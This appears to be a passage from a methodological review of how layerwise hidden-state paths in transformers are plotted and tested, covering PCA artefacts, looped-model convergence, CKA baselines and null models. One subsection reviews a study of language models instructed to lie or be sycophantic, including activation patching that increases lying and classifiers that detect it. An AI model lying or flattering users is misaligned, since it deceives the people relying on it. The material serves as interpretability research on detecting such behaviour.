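Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did disturb the states. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia texts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's state twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the feed-forward network. They fitted one PCA to the states from all the texts and all 64 recording points, which they treat as sublayers. They tested one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They replaced its state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of the first two components.

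Paths moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closer to the undisturbed path and varied less. Paths moved at layer 0 often ended far from it, and moves at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model develops stable channels that may correct errors. But the layer 31 result is little evidence about stability, because almost no layers remain after it to correct anything.

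The way they built the new states limits the other results. A grid point with coordinates z₁ and z₂ becomes the full vector

x = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

where μ is the average over all texts and sublayers, and v₁ and v₂ are the two component directions. Whatever distinguished this prompt from the average in the other 4,094 directions is gone. Even a "move" to the prompt's own coordinates would be a disturbance, and possibly a large one. The grid states also differ from one another only within the plane, so the experiment tests very few of the ways in which a state could be displaced.

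Fernando and Guitchounts then judged the return in the same plane. Suppose the undisturbed state is (3, 1, 5), the average state is (0, 0, 0), and the plot shows the first two coordinates. Moving the state to (−2, 1) in the plane also sets the third coordinate to its average, which gives (−2, 1, 0), about 7.1 away from the original. If later layers take the undisturbed state to (6, 2, 9) and the moved one to (6, 2, 0), the plot shows a perfect recovery even though the distance between the states has grown to 9.

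The axes come from a joint fit, so they may mostly reflect what all texts have in common at each depth. If a path returns along these axes, it could mean that the state again resembles a typical state for its layer, even if it has lost the content of the prompt.

Two details of the procedure could also explain why the path returns. If the researchers moved only the last token's state, attention could copy information back from the earlier tokens, which still had their original states. The state would really recover, but because of the context rather than any pull on the displaced state. The paper also describes replacing the activations at the input to attention. If the code changed only what attention receives, the residual stream would carry the original state past that step, and the path would return regardless of what the layers did. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large moves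 may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

### Ten turns per coordinate

In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts report that single coordinates of the residual stream trace "unstable periodic orbits". For each of the 4,096 coordinates, they plotted the value at each sublayer against its rate of change there and counted the full turns in the direction of travel. The average was 10.74 turns over the 64 sublayers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the sublayers.

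Almost any fluctuating quantity, whether the angle of a pendulum or the price of a share, circles clockwise in a plot of its rate of change against its value. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the rate is positive and the value is growing, and left in the lower half, where the rate is negative and the value is shrinking.

A random walk shows how many turns to expect from this alone. Let each sublayer add an independent, normally distributed step ξ to the coordinate, and let the rate of change be half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The plotted point then travels in the direction

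(ξₗ₊₁, (ξₗ₊₂ − ξₗ)/2)

and its next movement is

(ξₗ₊₂, (ξₗ₊₃ − ξₗ₊₁)/2)

The step ξₗ₊₂ moves from the vertical part to the horizontal part, and ξₗ₊₁ moves from the horizontal part to the vertical part with its sign reversed. This pushes the direction towards a quarter turn clockwise. The unrelated steps ξₗ and ξₗ₊₃ add noise, which reduces the average to √2/8, or about 0.18 of a turn. A path of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, so it makes about 11 turns.

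The reported 10.74 is therefore close to what unrelated changes would produce, so it is not evidence of periodic orbits. The shuffled control doesn't change this conclusion. If each point keeps its original rate of change after shuffling, the link between value and rate disappears, and the count drops to about zero for a random walk too.

### Orbits and drifts in looped models

In a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs repeatedly on its own output:

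sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, e)

Here s is the state and e is the model's encoding of the text, which many designs feed in again at every loop. For a given text, e doesn't change, so F is a single rule and the textbook definitions apply. Each text can have its own fixed point.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind that starts each run from a random state. They fitted PCA to the states of all tokens in a sequence, then plotted single tokens on the first six components, in three pairs. Many tokens converged to a point. The token "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette orbited in all three plots. The token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. They call this pattern a slider and suggest the model could use it to count loops.

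Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several random states and saw the same end points, orbits and drifts. Each restart is in effect a large disturbance, so this is better evidence of attraction than a single path that settles. However, the evidence comes from plots of selected tokens, and PCA can add oscillations that aren't in the hidden states.

Orbits and sliders are rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in a test set of school maths questions by its behaviour over 128 loops. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not settle when the question was given alone, and 0.14% did not settle when it followed the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. In a Llama model that other researchers had retrofitted with loops, the share rounded to zero.

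The classification is lenient. A token counts as settled if its cosine similarity to its final state is at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops, so an orbit that stays within about 18 degrees of the final state would also count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on that choice.

A closed loop in a plot can also come from a fixed point, if the analyst records the state several times during each pass through a repeated block. Suppose a block has two layers, with the rules x/2 + 1 and x/2 + 5. If we record the state after every layer, it ends up alternating between about 4.67 and 7.33. If we record it only after the second layer, it settles at about 7.33. Blayney and colleagues prove that when a block as a whole reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own fixed point. Their PCA plot of the retrofitted Llama shows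 the resulting cycle.

### Why small steps don't prove convergence

Shrinking steps between loops do not prove that a state is settling. Suppose a state moves in a straight line and its kth step has length 1/k. It has travelled about 2.9 units after 10 steps, 5.2 after 100, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million. The millionth step is only a millionth of a unit long, but the total distance grows without limit.

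If each step is at most c times as long as the one before, with c below 1, the state must converge. After a step of length s, the distance still to go is at most

s × c/(1 − c)

If the contraction factor c is 0.5, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most the length of the last step, but if c is 0.99, it can be 99 times that length. A stopping rule based only on step size can therefore stop far from the fixed point.

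Blayney and colleagues used 256 maths questions to measure the distance, in the full space, from the state at each loop to the state after 128 loops. This distance always ends at zero, even for a state that moves in a straight line at constant speed, so the useful measure is how early it becomes small. It fell rapidly in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama. In a fourth model, Ouro, the state kept drifting, although its individual steps became small. Ouro's developers had trained it with only four loops, so its drift over 128 is weak evidence of how it behaves at the depth people would normally use.

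Cosine similarity can hide such a drift. Among randomly initialised models that didn't receive the text again at each loop, Blayney and colleagues found one design in which the vectors grew without limit. Each update became small compared with the vector it was added to, so the direction hardly changed and the vectors appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity.

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) reports step sizes for a much smaller model, which has 57 million parameters and was trained with an average of eight loops.

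| Loop | Mean size of the step | Tokens whose predictions still change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.030 | 0.1% |

These steps shrink much faster than 1/k. Between loops 12 and 16, steps of length 1/k would shrink by a quarter, but Logan's shrank by almost four fifths. The ratio of each step's length to the previous one rises from about 0.56 early on to about 0.68 at the end, perhaps because the slowest tokens come to dominate the average. If it stayed at 0.68, all the steps after loop 16 would add up to only about 0.06. The model's prediction error also stayed the same from 8 to 32 loops. This is good evidence of settling, though it comes from one small model and a single training run.

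In other looped models, the hidden state keeps moving when the model runs for more loops than in training. In *Rectified Looped Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard looped model with 8 loops and plotted runs of different lengths in a shared PCA projection. In one example, the path ended at 31.2 on the first component after 4 loops, at 62.5 after 8 and at 388.3 after 24. The model's predictions were much worse with 32 loops than with 8. The model's block receives a signal about how far the run has progressed, so its update rule changes from loop to loop, and the 24-loop path is not simply a continuation of the 8-loop path.

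### Slowing down where there is no fixed point

A state can also slow almost to a halt and then move on. Take the rule

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + uₜ² + 0.0001

It has no fixed point, because every step is positive. The first step, from −0.5, is about 0.25. After 100 loops, the steps are shorter than 0.0002, and the path would look settled near zero in a plot. A little over 300 loops from the start, the state leaves that region and moves away faster and faster.

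Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, found this kind of slow passage in small networks trained to decide whether an input signal was positive or negative. Each network had a state of 16 to 20 numbers. In some of them, one fixed point vanished when the signal passed a critical strength, but just above this strength, states still lingered where the fixed point had been. In theory, the delay is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the distance from the critical strength, so it doubles when the signal is four times closer. Across seven networks, the measured exponent was −0.4997, compared with the predicted −0.5.

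### Orbits that are dying out

An orbit in a plot may be a permanent cycle or a slow spiral towards a fixed point. Near a fixed point, the rule is approximately linear. If δₜ is the deviation from the fixed point at loop t, then

δₜ₊₁ ≈ Jδₜ

where J is the table of F's derivatives at that point. A rotating part of the deviation corresponds to a pair of eigenvalues re^(±iω). At each loop, this part turns by the angle ω and its size changes by the factor r. It dies out if r is below 1, continues forever in the linear approximation if r is exactly 1, and grows if r is above 1.

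| r | Loops until 1% of the orbit's size remains | Size left after 128 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 458 | 28% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 88% |
| 1 | never | 100% |

With 42 loops per turn and r = 0.999, each turn would be only 4% smaller than the last. A plot of 128 loops shows about three turns, which would be hard to tell from a permanent orbit by eye.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested whether dying oscillations delay settling in two looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. In FPRM, the slow oscillation flips from side to side, and in HRM it is a spiral. Their theorem shows that such an oscillation can set the rate at which the rest of the state settles. If r is below 1, everything settles, but no faster than the oscillation dies out. If r is exactly 1, neither the oscillation nor the rest of the state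 ever settles.

To check this in the real models, Park and Rusch waited until a state was close to a solution, removed the oscillating part once or halved it, and let the model continue unchanged. The linear formula closely predicted how the rest of the state responded and how much sooner it settled. Removing FPRM's slowest oscillation cut its settling time from 218 to 162. But FPRM solved fewer puzzles when they kept suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, so the motion may be part of the computation.

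States can also orbit permanently. In one of Kim's networks, a fixed point lost its stability without vanishing, and nearby states kept circling it, taking about 42 loops to complete each turn near the onset. This network was 100% accurate, as were the networks without such orbits. Which behaviour a network learned depended strongly on its random starting weights, so you can't tell from a looped model's design or accuracy whether it settles.

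Checking only part of the equations can also mislead. Some designs carry the old state over through a fixed linear term and add a nonlinear correction. Such a model may not settle even if the linear term alone shrinks every deviation in the long run. The linear term did this in all of Kim's networks, with a factor of 0.90, but the full rule still had eigenvalues that reached or crossed 1.

### Turning without circling

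The angle between successive steps partly shows how a path rotates. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model in which three groups of layers loop separately. Within each group, the steps shrank quickly over the first 5 to 10 loops. The cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, a turn of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. They describe the path as a spiral whose steps can level off at a small length while their direction keeps changing.

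If every turn were 60 degrees in the same plane and the same direction, six equal steps would bring the state back to where it started. In the model's 768 dimensions, each turn can go in a new direction, so the cosine between neighbouring steps can't show that the state is circling. The PCA plots do show tight arcs within each group, but the axes were refitted for every sequence.

Pappone and colleagues propose stopping the loop when the difference between successive steps becomes small, instead of when the steps themselves do. If a state moves around a circle in turns of 60 degrees, this difference is as long as a step, so the rule would not stop the loop. But if a state drifts in a straight line at constant speed, the difference is zero, and the rule would stop the loop while the state is still moving. This could happen with one of Huginn's sliders if its drift were steady enough.

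### Settled states and right answers

Some researchers now train models to have attractors. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) want correct solutions to be stable and easy to reach from many starting states, so they start training runs from random states and add noise at each loop.

An attractor can correspond to a wrong answer. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, FPRM always met its stopping condition, which is that the state has nearly stopped changing, but 8.9% of its final answers were wrong.

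Conversely, a state can keep moving after the model has reached its answer. Park and Rusch built a model, QRR, whose output doesn't change when the state of any token rotates in a particular way. They measured how long each model took to come close to a solution and stay there, ignoring these rotations in QRR. The median was 122 passes through a layer for QRR, 234 for FPRM and 1,032 for HRM. A plot of QRR's raw states could show tokens still rotating long after the answer had stopped changing.

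## How can an impression from a plot be tested in the full space?

To test an impression from a plot, an analyst can check how much the projection kept, calculate the claimed quantity from the original vectors, and compare the result with data that lack the claimed structure. The comparison is necessary because calculations in the full space can also be misleading. For example, with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen sentences, random data can get nearly perfect scores on one popular similarity measure.

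### What did the projection keep?

PCA software usually reports one explained variance for all the points together. For a layerwise plot, a separate figure for each layer is more useful. Let W be the d × 2 matrix that projects onto the plot's axes, and let h̄ₖ be the average of the sentences at layer k. The plot then shows this share of the layer's variance:

Eₖ = Σᵢ ‖Wᵀ(hᵢₖ − h̄ₖ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢₖ − h̄ₖ‖²

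In the earlier example of sentences A and B at three layers, the plot captures 93% of the total variance. Eₖ is still zero at every layer, because the two sentences differ only in the direction the plot leaves out.

The same ratio for a single pair of sentences gives the share of their squared distance that the plot retains:

sᵢⱼₖ = ‖Wᵀ(hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)‖² / ‖hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ‖²

A random plane in d dimensions would retain 2/d of the squared distance between two hidden states on average, or about 0.05% when d is 4,096. If two paths converge in the plot while the share of squared distance that the plot retains falls, the projection may be responsible. For example, if the squared distance in the plot falls from 4 to 1 while the share falls from 40% to 10%, the true squared distance is 10 at both layers.

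t-SNE has no fixed axes, so it has no such share. An analyst can check its neighbours instead. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the page but not in the full space, and continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in the full space but not on the page. For n points and neighbourhoods of m points, *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives formulas equivalent to

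trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nm(2n − 3m − 1)) × Σ (r − m), summed over all false neighbours

continuity = 1 − 2/(nm(2n − 3m − 1)) × Σ (r̂ − m), summed over all lost neighbours

Here r is the false neighbour's rank by distance in the full space, and r̂ is the lost neighbour's rank on the page. With 20 sentences and neighbourhoods of five, the factor before the sum is 1/1,200. If every sentence has one false neighbour, trustworthiness is 0.98 when that neighbour is the sixth nearest in the full space and 0.83 when it is the fifteenth.

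Both scores run from 0 to 1. According to *Channel Charting* (2018), which maps radio users from their signals, low trustworthiness means that most points that look similar are really dissimilar. But even a random layout scores about 0.54 on average in the example with 20 sentences, and about 0.5 in large sets with small neighbourhoods, so a trustworthiness of 0.6 is poor. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) advises readers to care most about the trustworthiness of small neighbourhoods, and treats continuity as less important.

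In a joint map of all layers, the analyst should calculate these scores among the sentences at one layer. Otherwise a state's nearest neighbours may be the same sentence at the layers just before and after, and the map can score well even if it misplaces the sentences relative to each other. The scores also depend only on ranks, so the two versions of the 20-sentence t-SNE example, with and without private coordinates, would get the same scores even though their groups differ enormously in strength.

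The plot should also be stable. For t-SNE, the analyst can vary the seed and the perplexity and count how many of each sentence's neighbours in the plot stay the same. For PCA, the analyst can fit the axes separately to two random halves of the sentences and compare the two planes. For projection matrices W₁ and W₂, the sum of the squared entries of W₁ᵀW₂, divided by 2, is 1 for identical planes and about 2/d for unrelated ones. Even a stable feature can be an artefact, like the arch that PCA produces from a random walk.

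### Neighbours and arrangements

The choice of measure in the full space depends on whether the claim is about distance, relative distance, angle or neighbours. For neighbours, one can take two tables of hidden states for the same n items, such as a set of sentences and their paraphrases, or one set at two layers. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, define the overlap as

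overlap = average over i of |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ| / m

where Nᵢ and N′ᵢ are the m nearest neighbours of item i in the two tables. For unrelated tables the expected overlap is m/(n − 1). That is 0.01 for 1,024 items and ten neighbours, but 0.26 for 20 sentences and five neighbours, so an overlap of 0.3 would be strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole arrangements. For each table, we centre the rows and calculate the dot product of every pair, which gives the matrix G from the section on PCA. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

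CKA = Σ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ G′ᵢⱼ²)

The CKA between two arrangements of points is 1 if one is a rotated, shifted or evenly rescaled copy of the other. A high CKA therefore can't show that sentences and their paraphrases are in the same place, or that either set has contracted.

CKA can also be high when the two tables are unrelated. If both contain independent random numbers with equal variance in every dimension, CKA is about d/(n + d) for n sentences and d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.09 for 40,000 sentences, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.995 for 20. Random vectors in many dimensions have similar lengths and are almost at right angles, so both matrices have large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them similar. The variance of real hidden states usually lies in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline by an amount that differs from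 layer to layer.

### The length and direction of a path

Claims about the shape of a path need other measures. Pandey and colleagues calculate the path length by adding up the distances between successive layers. Their turning angle is the angle between successive updates:

θₖ = arccos(uₖ · uₖ₊₁ / (‖uₖ‖ ‖uₖ₊₁‖))

It is 0° if the path continues straight on and 180° if it doubles back. Independent steps in many dimensions turn by about 90°.

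Pandey and colleagues report mean angles of 41° to 48° for reasoning prompts and 15° to 18° for small changes of wording. They suggest that turning reflects the complexity of the computation. But a path with random steps turns more than any of these, so a large angle alone can't indicate complex computation. In an untrained network, the difference between the two kinds of prompt shrank to less than 3°. Training therefore contributes to the difference, but because the prompts weren't matched for length, the cause could still be prompt length or the long first-token vectors that trained models produce.

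A third measure divides the path length by the chord, the straight-line distance from start to end. For steps at right angles with lengths s₁, s₂ and so on, Pythagoras gives

length-to-chord ratio = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

This baseline is √M when the M steps are equal in length and lower when they are unequal.

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, built the baseline from the data. They followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through 12 models, mostly relatives of BERT. For each word, they generated 1,000 surrogate paths with the observed step lengths but random directions. The surrogate ratios averaged about 2.4, 3.4 and 4.7 for typical models with 6, 12 and 24 layers, close to √6, √12 and √24. The real paths had ratios of 5.29 in 12-layer BERT and 10.07 in 24-layer BERT.

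A ratio above the baseline means that some updates partly cancel others. Di Sipio and colleagues take this as evidence that the states move through a curved space, but updates can cancel in a flat space too. In the 12-layer BERT, only 45 of 1,100 turning angles were more than 10° from a right angle, so much of the cancellation is probably between updates several layers apart. A small DeBERTa model was an exception, with a slightly lower ratio than its surrogates and a p-value of 1.00, although Di Sipio and colleagues write in the text that p-values were below 0.005 in all cases.

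The surrogates also spread their directions evenly over all dimensions, which real updates may not do. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is rarely more than a few degrees from 90°. If the updates mostly stayed within 20 dimensions, over 40% of the angles would differ from 90° by more than 10° by chance. In the 24-layer BERT, 28% of the angles differed by that much. This rules out directions drawn evenly from the full space, but the updates could still be random within a smaller one.

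He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, used similar measures to compare words within a text. In Qwen3-4B, the layerwise paths of words at the end of a sentence were straighter than those of other words, by both turning and length-to-chord ratio. They report no surrogate paths. A single longer step could have lowered the ratio. In a path of 30 equal, orthogonal steps, making the last step ten times as long lowers the ratio from 5.5 to 3.4. This explanation is less likely because turning also fell, and their measure of it doesn't depend on step length. Punctuation is harder to rule out as an explanation, because they averaged each word's state with that of any attached punctuation, so the state for the last word of a sentence includes the full stop. Repeating the analysis without punctuation tokens would show how much of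 the straightening comes from the word itself.

### Choosing a null model

The random paths are one example of a null model, and the right one depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the general procedure. Its title recalls a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. The analyst creates B null versions of the model or data, runs the whole analysis on each, and compares the results with the observed score:

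p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

With 999 null versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Four kinds of null model are useful for layerwise paths.

| Null model | What it can rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled between sentences | Any grouping of these sentences would give the result | Something that goes with the label, such as length or punctuation |
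| Untrained network | The input words, the architecture or the analysis gives the result | Side effects of training, such as very long first-token vectors |
| Observed step lengths, random directions | PCA gives this shape to any path with such steps | Movement that all sentences share |
| Each step taken from another sentence at the same layer | The typical movement at each layer gives the result | Wording, length or other properties of the individual sentence |

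The analyst should shuffle labels between whole sentences, then recalculate all the distances. Shuffling pairs instead would treat distances that involve the same sentence as independent, which is the problem with Vasilenko's 28 pairs. Related sentences need a further restriction. Lee's 85 statements, for example, come from 17 cases with five versions each. If the labels mark contradictions and coherent controls, the analyst should shuffle them only among the versions of one case, so that every shuffle keeps the same cases in both groups.

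Comparison with an untrained network is a stricter test than it may seem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate features, on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Automatically generated explanations of the features scored similarly for trained models and models with randomised weights, so high scores don't show that the features reflect something the model learned. The study also tested models that kept the trained token embeddings but had all other weights randomised. This version is more useful for paraphrases because it preserves any similarity that comes from shared words and related embeddings.

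But random weights change many things at once. In Pandey and colleagues' untrained networks, the hidden states hardly changed direction from layer to layer, with cosine similarity between neighbouring layers staying above 0.92, compared with 0.35 to 0.85 in trained GPT-2. A comparison with untrained networks can therefore show that training matters, but not which effect of training is responsible.

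Random paths with the observed step lengths are suitable for testing claims about a single path, such as a turn at layer 20. They are too weak a test for claims about a whole set of sentences, because real sentences share much of their movement across layers, which independent random paths leave out. The last null model in the table keeps that shared movement by building each artificial path from one sentence's first step, another sentence's second step and so on. If these artificial paths form the same arch or end in the same region as the real ones, the plot mainly shows what the layers do to every sentence.

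Null data must go through every step of the analysis, including any choice the analyst made after seeing the results. If the analyst chose to plot the layer with the tightest groups out of 32, the plot for each null dataset should also show the layer where its groups are tightest.

### When numbers from the full space mislead

A debate about similarity between models shows how much such choices can matter. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. Convergence here means that different models arrange the same items in more similar ways, not that sentences move closer together across layers.

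Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can seem more alike. The first is width, because the CKA of unrelated data grows with the number of dimensions when the number of samples is fixed. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances for a high score. With purely random layers, the best CKA was higher for two 128-layer models than for two 2-layer models.

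To correct for both, they shuffle which text belongs to which image, using the same shuffle at every layer, and take the best match again. Repeating this gives a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

calibrated = max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the observed score is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.75, the calibrated score is 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with their texts. Before calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45 and the systematic rise disappeared. The correlation for a distance based on Procrustes alignment fell similarly, from 0.89 to 0.39, while that for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched the vision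 models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that representations converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and that most of the evidence for global convergence came from width and depth.

You et al. object that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. For unrelated data, the expected share is 2/n, or about 0.2% here.

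After the same kind of calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance, and the agreement generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this requirement stricter, the average neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and then 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score fell almost in parallel. The weighting makes some decline inevitable, since at the middle setting a 10% difference in length already reduces a link's weight to 0.39. The growth with model size also flattened, which is better evidence because the weighting doesn't guarantee it.

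The spanning tree is less global than it sounds, though, because at least half of its links join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and one link can serve at most two items. This may partly explain why the tree and neighbour scores have a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs of models. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. In both studies, relations between items survive calibration much better than exact distances do.

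The baseline for CKA can also vary across the layers of one model, because the number of directions that hold most of the variance differs from layer to layer even though the number of dimensions does not. If CKA between sentences and their paraphrases peaks in the middle layers, the analyst should check whether CKA between mismatched pairs peaks there too.

### Testing the rotation of the true–false direction

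Yang and colleagues' study of lying applies many of these checks to one plot, in which the arrow between the false and the true statements turns round in the lying condition. They measured the turn in the full space by calculating the cosine between the honest and lying arrows at each layer. They summarised the rotation as the largest drop in this cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. A drop of 2 is a complete reversal.

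To check that the result didn't depend on one wording, they wrote 156 instructions to lie. They also tested three other tasks. In one, the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from the viewpoint of a person sitting opposite. In another, it had to agree with a user's wrong opinion (sycophancy). The third, a negative control, was hallucination, in which the model answers wrongly because it doesn't know the right answer and so has none to reverse. For each task they shuffled the labels, such as true and false, 10,000 times.

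| Task | Mean rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Left and right | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (negative control) | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The evidence of rotation is strong for lying and the spatial task. Rotation was also weaker when the model failed to lie, at 1.030, though these cases came from only six instructions. But the other two results are the opposite of what the design predicts. For sycophancy, shuffled labels produced at least as much rotation as the real ones 63% of the time, although sycophancy is counted as a case of rotation in the main text. The negative control rotated less than the other tasks but significantly more than it did with shuffled labels. Yang and colleagues argue that the cosine means little for hallucination, because true and false statements don't separate along a single direction in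 that task.

Shuffled labels can produce so much rotation partly because the measure takes the largest drop over many pairs of layers. Shuffling may also preserve some of the real structure. A random group will rarely contain exactly half of the true statements, so the arrow between two random groups still points partly along the true–false direction. The cosine does not depend on the arrow's length, so even a small imbalance could reproduce much of the rotation. Putting equal numbers of true and false statements in each shuffled group would avoid this.

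Yang and colleagues also intervened in the model, using a method called activation patching. Llama's attention steps consist of many parallel parts called heads. During honest runs, they replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' average output during lying runs. Replacing only a handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, reproduced most of the effect on the answer. As they replaced more heads, the rotation and the tendency to lie both increased, while replacing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude only that the rotation and the lying have some common cause. Testing whether the rotation makes the model lie would require changing the direction itself while leaving the rest of the state alone, and then checking the answer.

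Their plots of single trials raise a different problem, because the axes are differences between labelled groups. Such axes separate almost any groups, even random ones. For example, 20 vectors of random noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, can be split at random into two groups of ten. Along the line between the two averages, the groups will be about 29 units apart, with a spread of only about 1 within each group. A plot would show two clearly separated clusters, but new vectors from the same source would show no separation.

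Axes of this kind therefore need testing on held-out data, which Yang and colleagues used when they measured their classifier's 90% accuracy. They also tried the classifier on role-play in which no instruction mentions lying, such as playing a salesperson who wants to close a deal. A classifier trained on explicit lies was right 68% of the time on role-play, compared with 82% for one trained on role-play and 33% for guessing. Only part of what separates the paths therefore carries over from explicit lies to role-play.

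### A protocol for one set of paraphrases

An analyst might have 40 sentences on different subjects, each with a paraphrase and a decoy. The decoy shares as many words with the original as the paraphrase does but has a different meaning. In a plot with first-layer axes, each sentence and its paraphrase seem to meet around layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The analyst could test this impression as follows (all results are invented).

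1. State the claim and its measure. The claim here is that paraphrases come closer relative to unrelated sentences. The measure is R, the mean distance between paraphrases divided by the mean distance between unrelated sentences. Use 20 of the sentences to settle on layer 20, and the other 20 for all the steps below.

2. Remove simple explanations. Give all texts the same final punctuation and similar lengths, leave out the first token, and run the analysis with both mean and last-token pooling.

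3. Check the plot. The plotted distance between paraphrases falls from 5.5 at layer 0 to 2.8 at layer 20. But the share of the squared distance that the plot retains falls from 30% to 3%, so the true distance has grown from 10 to 16.

4. Calculate the measure in the full space. The distance between unrelated sentences has grown from 12.5 to 40, so R has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The paraphrases are farther apart than before but much closer relative to other sentences. For the decoys, R has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, so shared words don't explain the result.

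5. Shuffle which paraphrase belongs to which sentence 999 times, with the same shuffle at every layer. If R never falls as much as in the real data, the p-value is 0.001. An analyst who had picked layer 20 using these same sentences would have to pick the best layer again for every shuffle.

6. Repeat the analysis in a network with the trained embeddings but random weights in the layers. If R stays near 0.8, the change depends on what the layers learned.

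7. Word the conclusion to match the measure. These results would support relative convergence for this model and this kind of sentence. They would contradict the impression that the paraphrases meet at a point, because the distance between them grew. A claim about an attractor would need a disturbance test as well.
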